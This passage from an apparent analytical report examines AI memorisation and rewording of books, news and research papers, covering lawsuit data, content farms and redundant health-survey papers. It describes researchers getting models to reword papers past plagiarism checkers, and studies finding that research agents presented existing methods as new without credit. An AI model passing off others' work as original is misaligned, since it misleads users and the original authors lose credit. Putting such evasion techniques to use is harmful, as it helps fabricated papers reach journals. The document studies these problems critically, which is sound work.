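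The summaries in the prompts may also have given the model some of the words that were counted as memorised. Suppose a summary says that Frodo decides, with his companion Sam, to go down to the marsh. If the model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and the book has the same sentence, all eight words count as memorised. Liu and colleagues removed any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but that doesn't catch words the model has rearranged.

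Cooper's remaining objection is that Liu and colleagues didn't run a negative control, a test on material the models can't have memorised. They could have run the same procedure on books published after the models' training ended, and any coverage they found would have been error.

Cooper accepts the longest matches as genuine. The longest in a single output ran to more than 460 words, too long to be a coincidence or a summary. The dispute is about how much of the 85–90% consists of such passages.

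Cooper complained that the paper didn't break down the matches by length. Another version, apparently a later revision, includes this breakdown and largely supports the complaint. That version separates tests by whether the extra training used other books by the same author or books by a different author.

| Length of matching run | Share of covered words, different author | Share of covered words, same author |
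|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Average coverage was 48.5% with a different author and 35.2% with the same one. Multiplying the figures suggests that runs of 50 words or more made up roughly 3% of the average book in the first case (0.056 × 48.5%) and less than 1% in the second. The share was much higher for a few books. With GPT-4o, such runs covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, which is too much to be explained by common phrases.

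In this version, Liu and colleagues also compared the models' outputs for one book with an unrelated book as a control, and still found 11.1% coverage. That is well below the main results, but it means chance matches are common. This control also can't detect leaks from the summary in the prompt, because the summary didn't describe the book used for comparison. In another test, they found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest match, but Cooper's concern is mainly about the short matches.

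The best evidence against leakage comes from GPT-4o without the extra training. Given summaries of the same kind, it averaged only 7.4% coverage, and no match was longer than 26 words. So the summaries alone don't produce high coverage. But Cooper suggests that training on literary prose may make a model better at turning a detailed summary back into book-like wording. A test on books published after the models' training would help settle this, but the revised paper still doesn't include one.

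The long passages show that the models had stored substantial parts of some books, and more of the popular ones. A book's coverage correlated at 0.70 with its number of ratings on Goodreads. On the present evidence, however, 85–90% is not a good estimate of how much of a book a model has memorised.

It is less clear where the models got the text. Of the 81 books, 80 were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. Liu and colleagues also searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages, and found most of those over 150 words in some form. Only about 13% were missing when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation, though about 90% were missing in their exact form. The exact search alone would have seemed to point to complete copies of the books as the source.

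The method makes little sense as a way to get a free book, because a user needs the book to write the summaries, pick out the matching fragments and put them in order. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book. Anyone who already has the text and wants a reworded version can paste it into a chatbot.

### What turns up in ordinary conversations

Better evidence about normal use comes from the lawsuits against OpenAI, in which the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, the company's expert searched them for articles by the news publishers in the case and found 24 verbatim reproductions, or about one per 830,000 conversations. OpenAI repeated the figure in an October brief, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes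 the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

The other searches also found very little.

| Who searched | For what | Conversations | Copies found | Copies per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 20 million | 24 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 20 million | 14 | 0.7 |
| The novelists' side | The same books | 108 million | 31 | 0.3 |

OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.02 and 1.1 per million, depending on the publisher. The passages were also short. Of the 14 from books, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. The longest news passages OpenAI mentions had 29 and 43 words. Many of these matches would be too short to prove memorisation by the 37-word standard, although a reader would still have received the copied words.

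Even a tiny rate can produce many copies because so many people use ChatGPT. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say that OpenAI moved tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations into compressed storage. At 1.2 per million, every 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim copies of these publishers' text. Because that rate is based on only 24 cases, the true number could easily be between about 8,000 and 18,000. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, the same rate would produce 1,200 copies a week, or about 62,000 a year.

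These copies would be spread over the more than 10.8 million works that the publishers say OpenAI copied, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Any one article would therefore hardly ever appear among them. But the count includes only publishers in the lawsuit, so it leaves out text copied from any other newspaper.

The publishers dispute the sample. They say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the first lawsuit began and replaced about a tenth of those selected for the sample. In their view, this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved pages from the web. They have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. If they are right, the figure of 24 is a poor measure of copying through retrieval. The loss of those conversations seems less likely to have hidden much copying from memory.

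Another worry is that the conversations might come from a period when OpenAI's safeguards were already working. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations from before it introduced a filter against copied text. Later filings give a total of 108 million conversations, which appears to combine the two sets. Experts for both sides in the news cases identified 68 alleged copies in that total, according to PPC Land, which is about 0.6 per million. The older conversations therefore don't seem to have contained more copying, though the experts may have used different search methods.

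OpenAI's expert also concluded that in 63 of the 68 cases the user would have known where the text came from. If that is correct, most of these copies did not pass off a reporter's words as ChatGPT's own, though they could still infringe copyright.

Experts found more copying when they deliberately tried to make OpenAI's models copy. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts and, according to OpenAI, got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works the publishers are suing over, with an average of less than 4.4% of each work's text. The New York Times alone has about six million articles in the case, and 2.6% of that is 156,000. For the novels, the longest continuous passage from 5.3 million prompts was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book. OpenAI's expert sent ordinary prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs.

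The low rates may not hold for other companies' chatbots or for newer models. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, OpenAI's model reproduced far less of Harry Potter than the other three, two of which didn't refuse. The models in the book case, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, are several generations old.

OpenAI's expert counted only verbatim copies of news articles, so the search would have missed any article that ChatGPT reworded. According to a letter OpenAI (2025) sent to the court, the publishers and their expert made a broader estimate, that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contained relevant content. In 20 million conversations, that would be 200 to 1,200, or roughly 8 to 50 times the number of verbatim copies. OpenAI cited the estimate to show that nearly all the conversations had nothing to do with the case. "Relevant" could cover many things besides paraphrase, so we can't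 tell from the estimate how much rewording took place.

### Copying plots and characters

When a model reuses a novel's plot or characters in new sentences, researchers call it non-literal copying. This is much closer to rewording than verbatim copying is. In 2024 Tong Chen and colleagues published CopyBench, a benchmark that tests for both non-literal and exact copying. Liu and colleagues point out that CopyBench, like most earlier work on memorisation, prompts models with text from the book itself.

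Plots have no equivalent of the 50-token rule. Two crime novels may both have a detective who drinks too much and a killer who turns out to be a colleague, without either writer having read the other. Even when a model can recount a particular plot, it may not have learned it from the book. OpenAI gives the example of Frodo Baggins, whom a model could learn about from thousands of reviews and blog posts about Tolkien. The novelists suing OpenAI complain that ChatGPT can summarise and outline their books. OpenAI answers that anyone can read such summaries free on the internet, which is also where a model might have learned them.

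The prompt can also make copying harder to measure. Liu and colleagues gave unmodified GPT-4o a summary of the opening of *Coraline* and asked it to write the scene in Gaiman's style. The model wrote about two elderly former actresses, their Highland terriers Hamish, Andrew and Jock, and an old man upstairs who says he is training a mouse circus. It also kept the joke that the neighbours call Coraline "Caroline". Hardly any of the sentences resemble Gaiman's, which are much plainer. Anyone who has read the book would recognise the scene, but a search for long verbatim passages would find nothing.

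All those details were in the summary, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o remembered the book. To test whether it did, researchers would have to give the model little more than a title and check its story for details that reviews and online summaries leave out. This would be easiest with obscure books, which few people have summarised, but models seem least likely to have memorised those.

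## How much AI rewording of news and books has been found?

Investigators have caught websites using AI to reword hundreds of news articles, in one case more than 300 in a single day. The investigators mostly studied published pages, since outsiders can't see what people paste into chatbots. Their totals are hard to compare because some counted websites, others counted articles, and the largest totals include a lot of AI text that wasn't reworded from anyone else's work.

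### Counting websites

In *Plagiarism-Bot?*, Brewster, Wang and Palmer (2023) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, identified 37 sites that used chatbots to rewrite articles from outlets such as CNN, Reuters and The New York Times without crediting them. This early count depended on website owners being careless, because all 37 sites had published at least one article with a chatbot's error message still in it, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot rewrite this title".

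The Pakistani site GlobalVillageSpace ran a story about the American football player Darren Waller that ended with a chatbot's note about trying to make the article "Google-friendly". The story's opening sentence contained two phrases from a New York Times article, "passion for music" and "escape from the football field". Another site, Roadan, published a rewritten version of a copyrighted Financial Times story along with a chatbot's refusal to rewrite it. When NewsGuard asked the sites for comment, someone at a third site, LiverpoolDigest, replied that all its articles were "unique and human made" but then didn't answer a question about the error messages.

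Searching for AI error messages gives good evidence about the sites it catches, but it misses any site whose owner deletes the messages, which takes one line of code. Brewster and colleagues guessed, reasonably, that there were probably hundreds or thousands more such sites. The method also undercounts copying within each site. GlobalVillageSpace had published 17 articles with error messages in six months, and nobody knows how many others it had rewritten without leaving an error message. Grammarly's plagiarism checker failed to find the source of 34 of the 43 rewritten articles that NewsGuard gave it.

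Thirty-seven sites is not many by older standards. A man in North Carolina ran a network of roughly 100 sites that had been plagiarising stories from major news organisations since at least 2015, well before ChatGPT was released.

NewsGuard's more recent figure is far larger, but it measures something different, the number of "AI content farms". According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, NewsGuard and Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, have identified 3,006 of these sites. Pangram's software flags sites where much of the text seems to come from AI, and human analysts remove the false positives. A site is listed if a significant share of its content is AI-generated, it doesn't disclose this, and its layout suggests that human journalists wrote the articles.

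None of these conditions requires copying. One site on the list, News 24, reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship of the Super Bowl over the halftime performer. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl, so the site had made the story up rather than reworded another reporter's work. The list also includes 358 sites linked to a pro-Russian influence operation. The rise from 37 to 3,006 sites therefore doesn't mean that rewording increased 81-fold.

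NewsGuard's count of content farms more than doubled in a year, with an average of 125 to 250 sites added each month. NewsGuard now adds 300 to 500 a month. People may be starting these sites faster, or the new automatic system may be finding them faster.

Counts by different people also vary widely. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found five times as many sites as NewsGuard in French alone. Copying is a larger part of what Manach describes. The articles that first caught his attention were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews or AI paraphrases of articles by real journalists. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, so they must average at least 25 each.

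Counting websites is a poor way to measure harm because a site costs so little to start. A reporter for 404 Media, a technology news site, paid $365.63 for an automated site, with help from a freelancer on Fiverr. The site published dozens of ChatGPT-rewritten articles in a week, in perfect English. Someone with fifty such sites might publish a version of the same stolen article on each, or leave most of them nearly empty.

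Article counts avoid this problem, though they can also include more than copying. In 2024 the security company Recorded Future reported on a Russian network it called CopyCop, which used AI to plagiarise, translate and edit articles from mainstream outlets for readers in the United States, Britain and France. The network published more than 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. CopyCop also changed what the articles said to suit its politics, so the loss of credit was only part of the harm to its victims.

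### Publishers caught in 2026

In April 2026, a team led by Maggie Harrison Dupré, a reporter at the news site Futurism, checked one day of National Today's articles and gave up after finding over 300 cases of plagiarism, according to a summary in Dave's Computer Tips' *AI Plagiarism Running Rife*. National Today, owned by the public relations firm TOP Agency, seems to have begun as a calendar of holidays and birthdays. The plagiarized sources ranged from leading newspapers to small local newsrooms. National Today placed the rewritten stories in sections with names such as Sacramento Today and Cleveland Today, and they appeared in Google News beside the work of local reporters.

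The rewriting software made some strange mistakes. In a story about the Artemis 2 moon flight, it called the astronaut Reid Wiseman "John Doe" and his late wife "Jane Doe". It also called the governor of Iowa, Kim Reynolds, "John Doe". Any editor who read the articles would have noticed these mistakes, which are far more obvious than the small, plausible changes that make fluent rewrites hard to catch.

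The team stopped counting, so 300 is a minimum for that day. At that rate, the site would copy more than 100,000 articles a year, but one day is weak evidence for a yearly total.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found much faster copying by a podcast network called The Daily News Now!, or DNN. On January 31, Duke University's student newspaper published an article about a pole vaulter, Gemma Tutton. Seventeen minutes later, DNN's show Durham News Today released an episode in which an AI-generated host repeated almost all the article's facts, often in the same order, and several of its phrases. Indicator found nearly 30 more episodes that seemed to borrow heavily from the same newspaper, typically released about 15 minutes after the article.

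DNN had at least 433 shows and had published more than 350,000 episodes since January 23, or roughly 11,000 a day. Indicator checked just over 100 episodes from seven shows and often found facts, structure and phrases that matched articles from outlets such as TechCrunch, The Verge and the Toronto Star. It checked about one episode in 3,500, too few to estimate how much of the network's output was copied.

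DNN's founder, Corey Cambridge, said that the system summarises publicly available reporting and doesn't target any single publication, and that the examples were errors and a tiny fraction of the total. That could be true of the examples across the network as a whole. But some 30 episodes were based on one student newspaper's stories, each published about 15 minutes after the original, which looks more like a routine practice than a series of errors.

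The fake blogs of the 2000s also collected posts automatically from RSS feeds, so speed alone isn't new. But those blogs were unreadable, while people can get most of the story from a DNN episode. The audio copy is also harder to find than a text one, because anyone comparing the words must first transcribe it.

The Nota case shows most clearly how the rewording happened, because one of the people responsible described it. Nota sells AI tools to newsrooms, and in September 2025 it launched 11 local news sites. Their articles were supposed to come from public material such as press releases and videos of council meetings. Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the publisher of the Henrico Citizen, a local outlet in Virginia, complained to Axios Richmond about copied stories. Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, then found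 more than 70 stories that used the work of at least 53 journalists at 29 outlets without credit, along with more than 30 copied images.

One of Nota's two part-time editors told Poynter that he had taken articles from local outlets, run them through Nota's AI tools and published the results under his own name. He said the company wanted 10 to 15 stories a day and that ordinary reporting could never meet that quota. Another journalist on the project, who listened to recordings of meetings and worked only from official sources, produced 10 to 15 stories a week.

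The rewrites kept most of the structure and information of the originals. One was based on a Kansas City Star article from earlier the same day and still explained why "The Star" was not naming some students, though it mentioned the newspaper nowhere else. Another reported in March 2026 that Utah's legislature had passed a day care bill, but its source was a television station's story from February 2024. Nota's articles also turned paraphrases into quotations, attributing words to people who had not said them.

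The 70 stories Poynter found would be about a week's work at the rate the editor described. Either Poynter found only some of the stories copied from local journalists, or most of what the sites published over six months was not copied from them. Few people may have seen the stories. Nota's chief executive said that they got "maybe three, six, nine views" each, probably from the company's own engineers. Nota dismissed the editor and closed all 11 sites within days of reporters' first questions.

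In a similar dispute near Chicago, The Record North Shore, which covers eight communities, is suing the company behind North Shore Weekly for republishing its reporting and photographs, and is seeking an injunction (Culpepper, 2026, *A nonprofit news outlet in Chicago’s suburbs sues an AI competitor*). So far these are one side's allegations, but the case is unusual because the accused copier is a direct local rival rather than an anonymous site abroad.

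The operator with the largest apparent audience was Brown Brothers Media, run by three Australian brothers. It bought established online publications, including Space Daily and Silicon Canals, and filled them with AI-generated articles. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, counted many thousands of articles a month. The company claimed in 2025 that its sites received more than 50 million page views a month, and its articles often appeared at the top of Google News. The publications it bought already had recognized names and a presence in search results, which an anonymous spam blog would have to build.

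Plagiarism was one of several accusations against the company, along with invented stories and fake authors. The figure of many thousands covers everything the sites published, so it is little help in estimating how many articles reworded someone else's.

The company deleted large amounts of material once Futurism began asking questions, and later admitted that some of its bylines "did not identify real people". On September 30, thirteen days after the first article, Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being. According to Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, published in late November, however, the company kept publishing AI stories after the exposure, under real people's names or a general "editorial team" byline. Both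 accounts can be true if the second describes the thirteen days before the September 30 report, or if the company has started publishing again since.

### What AI assistants take from the news

When an assistant such as ChatGPT rewords news, it is usually answering a question. The answer isn't published on a website under an invented byline, so counts of content farms miss it. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) studied this kind of rewording by testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and xAI's Grok on Canadian news in February 2026.

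In one test, researchers turned off web search and asked AI models about 2,267 news stories from roughly the previous two years. For stories from before a model's training ended, 74% of answers showed at least partial knowledge of the event, and 92% of those answers gave no source. The second figure is less damning than it sounds, because nobody owns the facts of a news event, and a person asked what the central bank did last June doesn't usually name a newspaper either.

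The 74% is probably too high as well. Later stories served as a control, but the cheaper ChatGPT model gave answers that counted as partial knowledge for 72% of them. Most of those answers were wrong. When asked about a Calgary water crisis caused by a burst main, the model invented a flash flood. Accuracy is a better measure of what the models had learned. Among answers counted as showing some knowledge of an earlier story, the cheaper models were accurate 37% of the time and the companies' best models 48%. For later stories, the figures were 11% and 7%. So the models had learned a good deal of Canadian news, though Bridgman and Owen acknowledge that some of it may have come from news agencies, Wikipedia or other public text.

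The other test is closer to rewording. Bridgman and Owen turned on web search in four assistants and asked each about the subjects of 140 recent articles from seven outlets, some free and some paywalled. Their first questions were general and didn't mention the outlet or ask for sources, since most people ask that way. These questions produced 560 answers. A language model judged whether each answer covered the article's distinctive reporting, meaning its particular events, people and findings, rather than just its general topic.

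| Assistant | Covered distinctive reporting | Linked to a Canadian news site | Named the outlet when the question named it and asked for sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% | 97% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% | 86% |

The first two columns cover the general questions. Answers to those questions named some Canadian source in the text 28% of the time, but they named the outlet whose article was being tested only 1% to 16% of the time, depending on the assistant. The last column shows that assistants can name an outlet, but that test was easy because the question had already given them the name.

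Most of the answers classed as "covered" were partial summaries, which included only some of the article's reporting. These made up 57% of all answers (about 318). Another 8% (about 44) were close paraphrases, and just under 2% (about 9) reproduced the text verbatim. If rewording means retelling a whole article in new sentences, about one answer in 13 in the audit did so. The partial summaries are more like what the radio presenter did with the hospital investigation, except that the presenter named the newspaper.

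An answer that matches an article may also have come from another source. Assistants covered paywalled articles almost as often as free ones (64% against 70%), and Bridgman and Owen think this is mainly because other outlets carry the same news for free. If so, the assistant may never have opened the paywalled article. In some of the records, though, an assistant cited a paywalled page directly and reproduced much of its text.

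The audit found nine verbatim copies in 560 answers, or about 16,000 per million, while OpenAI's expert found 1.2 per million in ChatGPT's logs. Both figures can be right because the samples differed. The audit's questions were all about recent news, and web search was always on. The logs contained conversations about everything from recipes to computer code, and the expert searched them only for articles by the publishers in the lawsuit. The audit is therefore more useful to a newspaper that wants to know how assistants treat its work, while the logs are a better guide to how often an ordinary conversation contains a copied article.

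The audit has some weaknesses. It tested the companies' cheaper models through APIs instead of the apps people normally use, though a pilot with more expensive models gave similar results. Bridgman and Owen also relied on Claude, one of the four assistants they tested, for much of the research, from the study's design to the analysis. They checked the work themselves. They conclude that many readers would have little need to visit the original article, but they measured only what the answers contained and did not track whether readers went on to visit it.

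### Books and encyclopedias

A simple count of books copied with AI would mix together different practices. In August 2023 the American writer Jane Friedman found several books on sale at Amazon under her name that she hadn't written and believed were produced by AI. This was almost the reverse of plagiarism, which puts the copier's name on someone else's words. A book sold openly as a summary of a bestseller names its source, so it raises only a question of copyright. A reworded book with a new title and an invented author is the closest equivalent of a spun article, and the hardest to find because nothing on the cover points to the original.

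The number of titles on sale, like the number of content farms, is a poor measure of copying. In September 2023 Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day. An author could still publish more than a thousand books a year under that limit, and all of them could be worthless without being copied.

Some articles in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, were almost identical to Wikipedia's and carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and change its articles, even for profit, as long as they give credit and release the result on the same terms. A near-copy that meets those conditions is neither plagiarism nor infringement. The relevant articles here are those that follow Wikipedia's structure and facts in new sentences without the notice. Any single figure for the overlap between the two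 encyclopedias would combine both kinds.

### Has rewording increased?

None of these counts compares the amount of rewording before and after AI tools arrived. NewsGuard, Futurism and the others looked only for AI text, so their counts leave out rewording done without AI. Some people who now use a chatbot to rewrite news would have used an article spinner ten years ago, so AI rewording can grow quickly while the total amount of rewording grows slowly or not at all.

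The old tools were still in use ten months after the release of ChatGPT, which rewords text more fluently. In September 2023 MSN, Microsoft's news site, carried an obituary of the basketball player Brandon Hunter that someone had plainly run through a synonym-swapping program. Scientific American traced the obituary to an article on TalkBasket, a small specialist site, and found that MSN had published dozens of similar pieces within a week. One said that a Manchester United footballer "was affected by an harm for a interval".

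To measure the change, researchers could randomly sample news pages from, say, 2019 and 2026, search for an earlier article about the same event as each page, and compare both facts and wording. Metales and colleagues' results suggest looking for later articles with few names, figures or quotations of their own. Researchers would have to exclude licensed agency stories and articles based on the same press release, which can be mistaken for plagiarism.

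Even a good study of this kind would miss private rewording, including most of the answers that assistants give about the news.

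## What has AI rewording done to research publishing?

Medical research allows a closer before-and-after comparison than news does, because databases record the date, title and abstract of nearly every paper. The most detailed count, of papers that use one American health survey, shows that repetition rose steeply after 2022. It is much weaker evidence that language models caused the rise.

### Repeated studies of one health survey

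The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects data from thousands of Americans through interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can download the data. A researcher can pick one measurement, such as vitamin D in the blood, and one condition, such as depression, then run a standard test for a link between them and write up the result. A paper that repeats a published analysis with only trivial changes is called a redundant publication.

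In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (2025), Maupin, Suchak and colleagues searched PubMed, a large index of medical research, for NHANES papers published between January 2021 and July 2025, and found 15,597 records. They removed comments and papers on a separate Korean survey, then looked for titles that matched a list of 217 measurements and 162 outcomes, which left 3,465. They read the titles and abstracts of these and kept papers that studied the same measurement and outcome as another paper, in the same national population. Different survey years or a slightly different age range didn't make a paper new, but studying a specific group, such as cancer survivors, did.

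That left 411 redundant papers on 156 pairs. For example, six papers in one year examined the link between chronic kidney disease and the "oxidative balance score", a rating of diet and lifestyle. The 411 include the first paper on each pair, which may be original. Excluding those leaves 255 repeats.

| Year | Redundant papers | All NHANES papers | Redundant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3 | 1,944 | 0.2% |
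| 2022 | 12 | 2,535 | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 198 | 5,182 | 3.8% |

Between 2022 and 2024, then, redundant papers increased almost 17-fold while all papers on the survey doubled.

The search probably exaggerates the growth somewhat. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) had identified 341 questionable NHANES papers, about nine in ten of them from 2022 or later. Maupin and colleagues took their list of topics from that study and added to it from recent literature, so their search would find fewer repeats among older papers. The search also started in 2021, so it would have missed a 2021 paper that repeated one from 2019. These biases seem too small to produce a 17-fold rise by themselves.

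### What caused the rise?

Maupin and colleagues write that their counts "do not provide the mechanism by which it is happening". The rise followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but they didn't test whether AI had written any of the 411 papers.

They suspect paper mills, businesses that write research papers and sell places on the author list. A mill could have a model reword one paper several times and sell each version to a different customer. Journals often received papers on the same pair at about the same time, which fits this explanation but not someone pasting a published article into a chatbot, because in many cases no article had been published yet. If a mill did write both papers, it copied its own work rather than taking an outside researcher's idea.

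Coincidence could also explain papers that arrive together. Hundreds of researchers were using the same survey, free software and few fashionable health scores, so some of them were bound to choose the same pair. Maupin and colleagues accept that they can't tell a paper mill from a researcher who used a chatbot to enter an unfamiliar field and didn't know what others had published. But elsewhere they say they see no plausible explanation for the overall surge except hidden common authors, which is more than their evidence supports.

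Papers based on other datasets have surged too, at different times. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) used publication counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the number of papers based on each of 36 health datasets. For nine of them, including NHANES, the number of papers rose well above the forecast and the papers showed signs of mass production, such as increasingly formulaic titles. These nine datasets accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast and three times the 2022 figure. Genomics papers, the comparison group, grew by a factor of 1.4.

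NHANES papers broke from their trend in 2023, papers on a US database of drug side effects did so in 2024, and papers on two other datasets accelerated most in 2025. If the release of ChatGPT were the whole cause, papers on all four datasets would presumably have accelerated together. It seems more likely that people found a template that worked and reused it on one dataset after another, with AI perhaps making each paper quicker to write. Most of the extra papers apply the same analysis to different variables rather than copying one another, so the figure of 11,577 isn't a count of reworded papers.

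### Rewording a paper to pass a plagiarism check

Maupin and colleagues made three reworded papers, each in about two hours, to test whether they could get past the usual checks. For each one, they started from a topic that already had five or six published papers and asked a model to rewrite existing papers with different sentence structures to avoid plagiarism detection. They then changed the group of people supposedly studied, altered the numbers to match, and corrected the model's mistakes by hand.

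They ran the results through iThenticate, a leading plagiarism checker for research.

| Topic | Model | Total text matched | Largest match with one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-health score and gum disease | GPT-5 | 26% | 5% |
| Body shape and infertility | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 4% |
| Oxidative balance score and kidney disease | GPT-4o | 14% | 2% |

The publisher Springer Nature advises editors to look mainly at how much a paper matches each single source, and says that a match of 1% to 5% is generally not a sign of plagiarism. All three papers pass by that standard. Three papers are too few to show how often the trick would work, and Maupin and colleagues don't claim that theirs would have got past an editor or a peer reviewer.

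Altering the numbers makes these papers fabrications as well as copies. It also removes a useful clue to the copying, since unchanged figures linked the spun abstract about tweets to its source.

Hong (2025), in *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, describes handling, as an editor, more than 20 submissions in a few months that were apparently AI rewrites of published studies, with closely matching structure, methods, figures and tables. iThenticate matched 2–5% of their text, compared with 10–15% for a typical genuine paper. Genuine papers presumably score higher because they use their field's standard phrases, which these submissions had replaced with vaguer ones.

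Nearly all of Hong's cases named one or two authors at a well-known university, but when Hong checked, those people didn't exist. This is odd, since a person who doesn't exist can't use a publication to win a promotion. Hong suspects somebody was testing an AI system on journals but can't prove it. Hong rejected the papers immediately and found them fairly easy to spot because each copied a single study. A paper assembled from several sources would be harder to catch.

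Older copies are still being discovered too. In October 2026, IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers over tortured phrases, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026). Spick and colleagues note that such phrases are rare in the newer formulaic papers.

### When a research agent reuses an idea

Whoever sent Hong those manuscripts chose a paper to copy. But a research agent, a system that uses a language model to propose or carry out studies, can reuse someone's method even when its user asked for a new one.

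Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had 13 experts examine 50 research documents written by such systems. Thirty-six were new proposals on 12 topics in language processing, generated by an agent that Si and colleagues built in 2024. The other 14 were examples that earlier papers had published to demonstrate their agents. The experts searched for existing work with the same method, often for more than an hour per document, and scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5. A 4 meant that a significant part of the proposal's method came from a few earlier works without credit, and a 5 meant that its method matched existing work step by step. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism.

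Here is an invented example of a 5. A published paper describes having a model answer each question in five languages and keeping the most common answer. An agent then proposes the same method under the name "cross-cultural consensus decoding", without citing the paper and possibly without repeating any of its sentences.

The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a score of 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi asked the source papers' authors whether they agreed, which left 12 confirmed cases (24%). Only two documents were rated completely novel. This was surprising because experts in the study by Si and colleagues had judged the same agent's ideas more novel than human ones. Those experts, however, had not been told to look for a source.

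Automated checks did badly at detecting AI-reworded plagiarism. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 proposals that each deliberately plagiarised one known paper. Turnitin, which matches text, and OpenScholar, which searches scientific papers, both scored 0%. Language models did better when given the source paper along with the proposal, so the main difficulty was finding the source.

The 24% figure may be too high, because Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume that the documents were plagiarised, which may have led them to see copying in ordinary similarity. During peer review, Gupta and Pruthi replied that the task is like looking for bugs in software, where people who expect bugs find more of them and others can then confirm that the bugs are real. But it is easier to confirm that a program crashes than that two methods are similar enough to count as plagiarism, because similarity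 is a matter of degree. The researchers who wrote the source papers aren't neutral judges of that either, since it was their own work that had supposedly been taken.

The sample was also small and not random. The 12 experts who rated the new proposals each chose three out of five, and only one expert rated each proposal. The remaining expert was the paper's first author, who had rated ten of the published examples in exploratory work and given six of them a 4 or higher. Some scores changed after the source authors replied, but up to half of the 12 confirmed cases could come from those ten documents. Even a random sample of 50 would leave a range of roughly 14% to 37% around the estimate. A single agent wrote 40 of the documents, and it retrieved related papers before writing, with instructions not to copy them.

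The study's most serious gap is that its experts examined no human-written proposals, though human researchers also reinvent methods and miss relevant papers. When a reviewer raised this, Gupta and Pruthi had a model search old peer reviews of 990 human papers for complaints that amounted to a 4 or a 5. It found them for between 0.8% and 6.3% of papers, depending on the conference. This probably understates the human rate, because the people who wrote those old reviews hadn't been asked to presume plagiarism or to spend an hour looking for it. The study is good evidence that research agents of 2024 sometimes passed off existing methods as new, but it doesn't show how much more often they did so than people.

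### Have newer research agents improved?

The closest follow-ups use newer models but don't repeat the search for copied work. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) asked six experts to rate proposals from five systems, including ones based on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best two averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. But each system wrote only one proposal, and the experts were again rating how novel it seemed, the kind of judgement Gupta and Pruthi had called into question.

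In *Evolving and Executing Research Plans via Double-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a team of GPT-5 agents to generate 120 papers on Gupta and Pruthi's 12 topics. A language model scored the research plans for quality. The average score rose as the agents revised their plans, but nobody checked whether the plans came from existing papers.

A model's opinion is a poor substitute for that check. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compares leading models' judgements of 1,381 research ideas with those of human experts. The models gave reasons similar to the experts' but reached significantly different verdicts on novelty. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five complete papers, which AI reviewers rated low on novelty. Low novelty isn't plagiarism, because a paper can lack new ideas and still cite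 all its sources.

Checking ideas one at a time may also miss how much they resemble each other. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a thousand proposals could each look new against the literature but still follow a handful of templates. Something similar seems to have happened with the papers based on health surveys. Each tested a slightly different link, and the surge became obvious only when somebody counted the papers.

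### Who is harmed?

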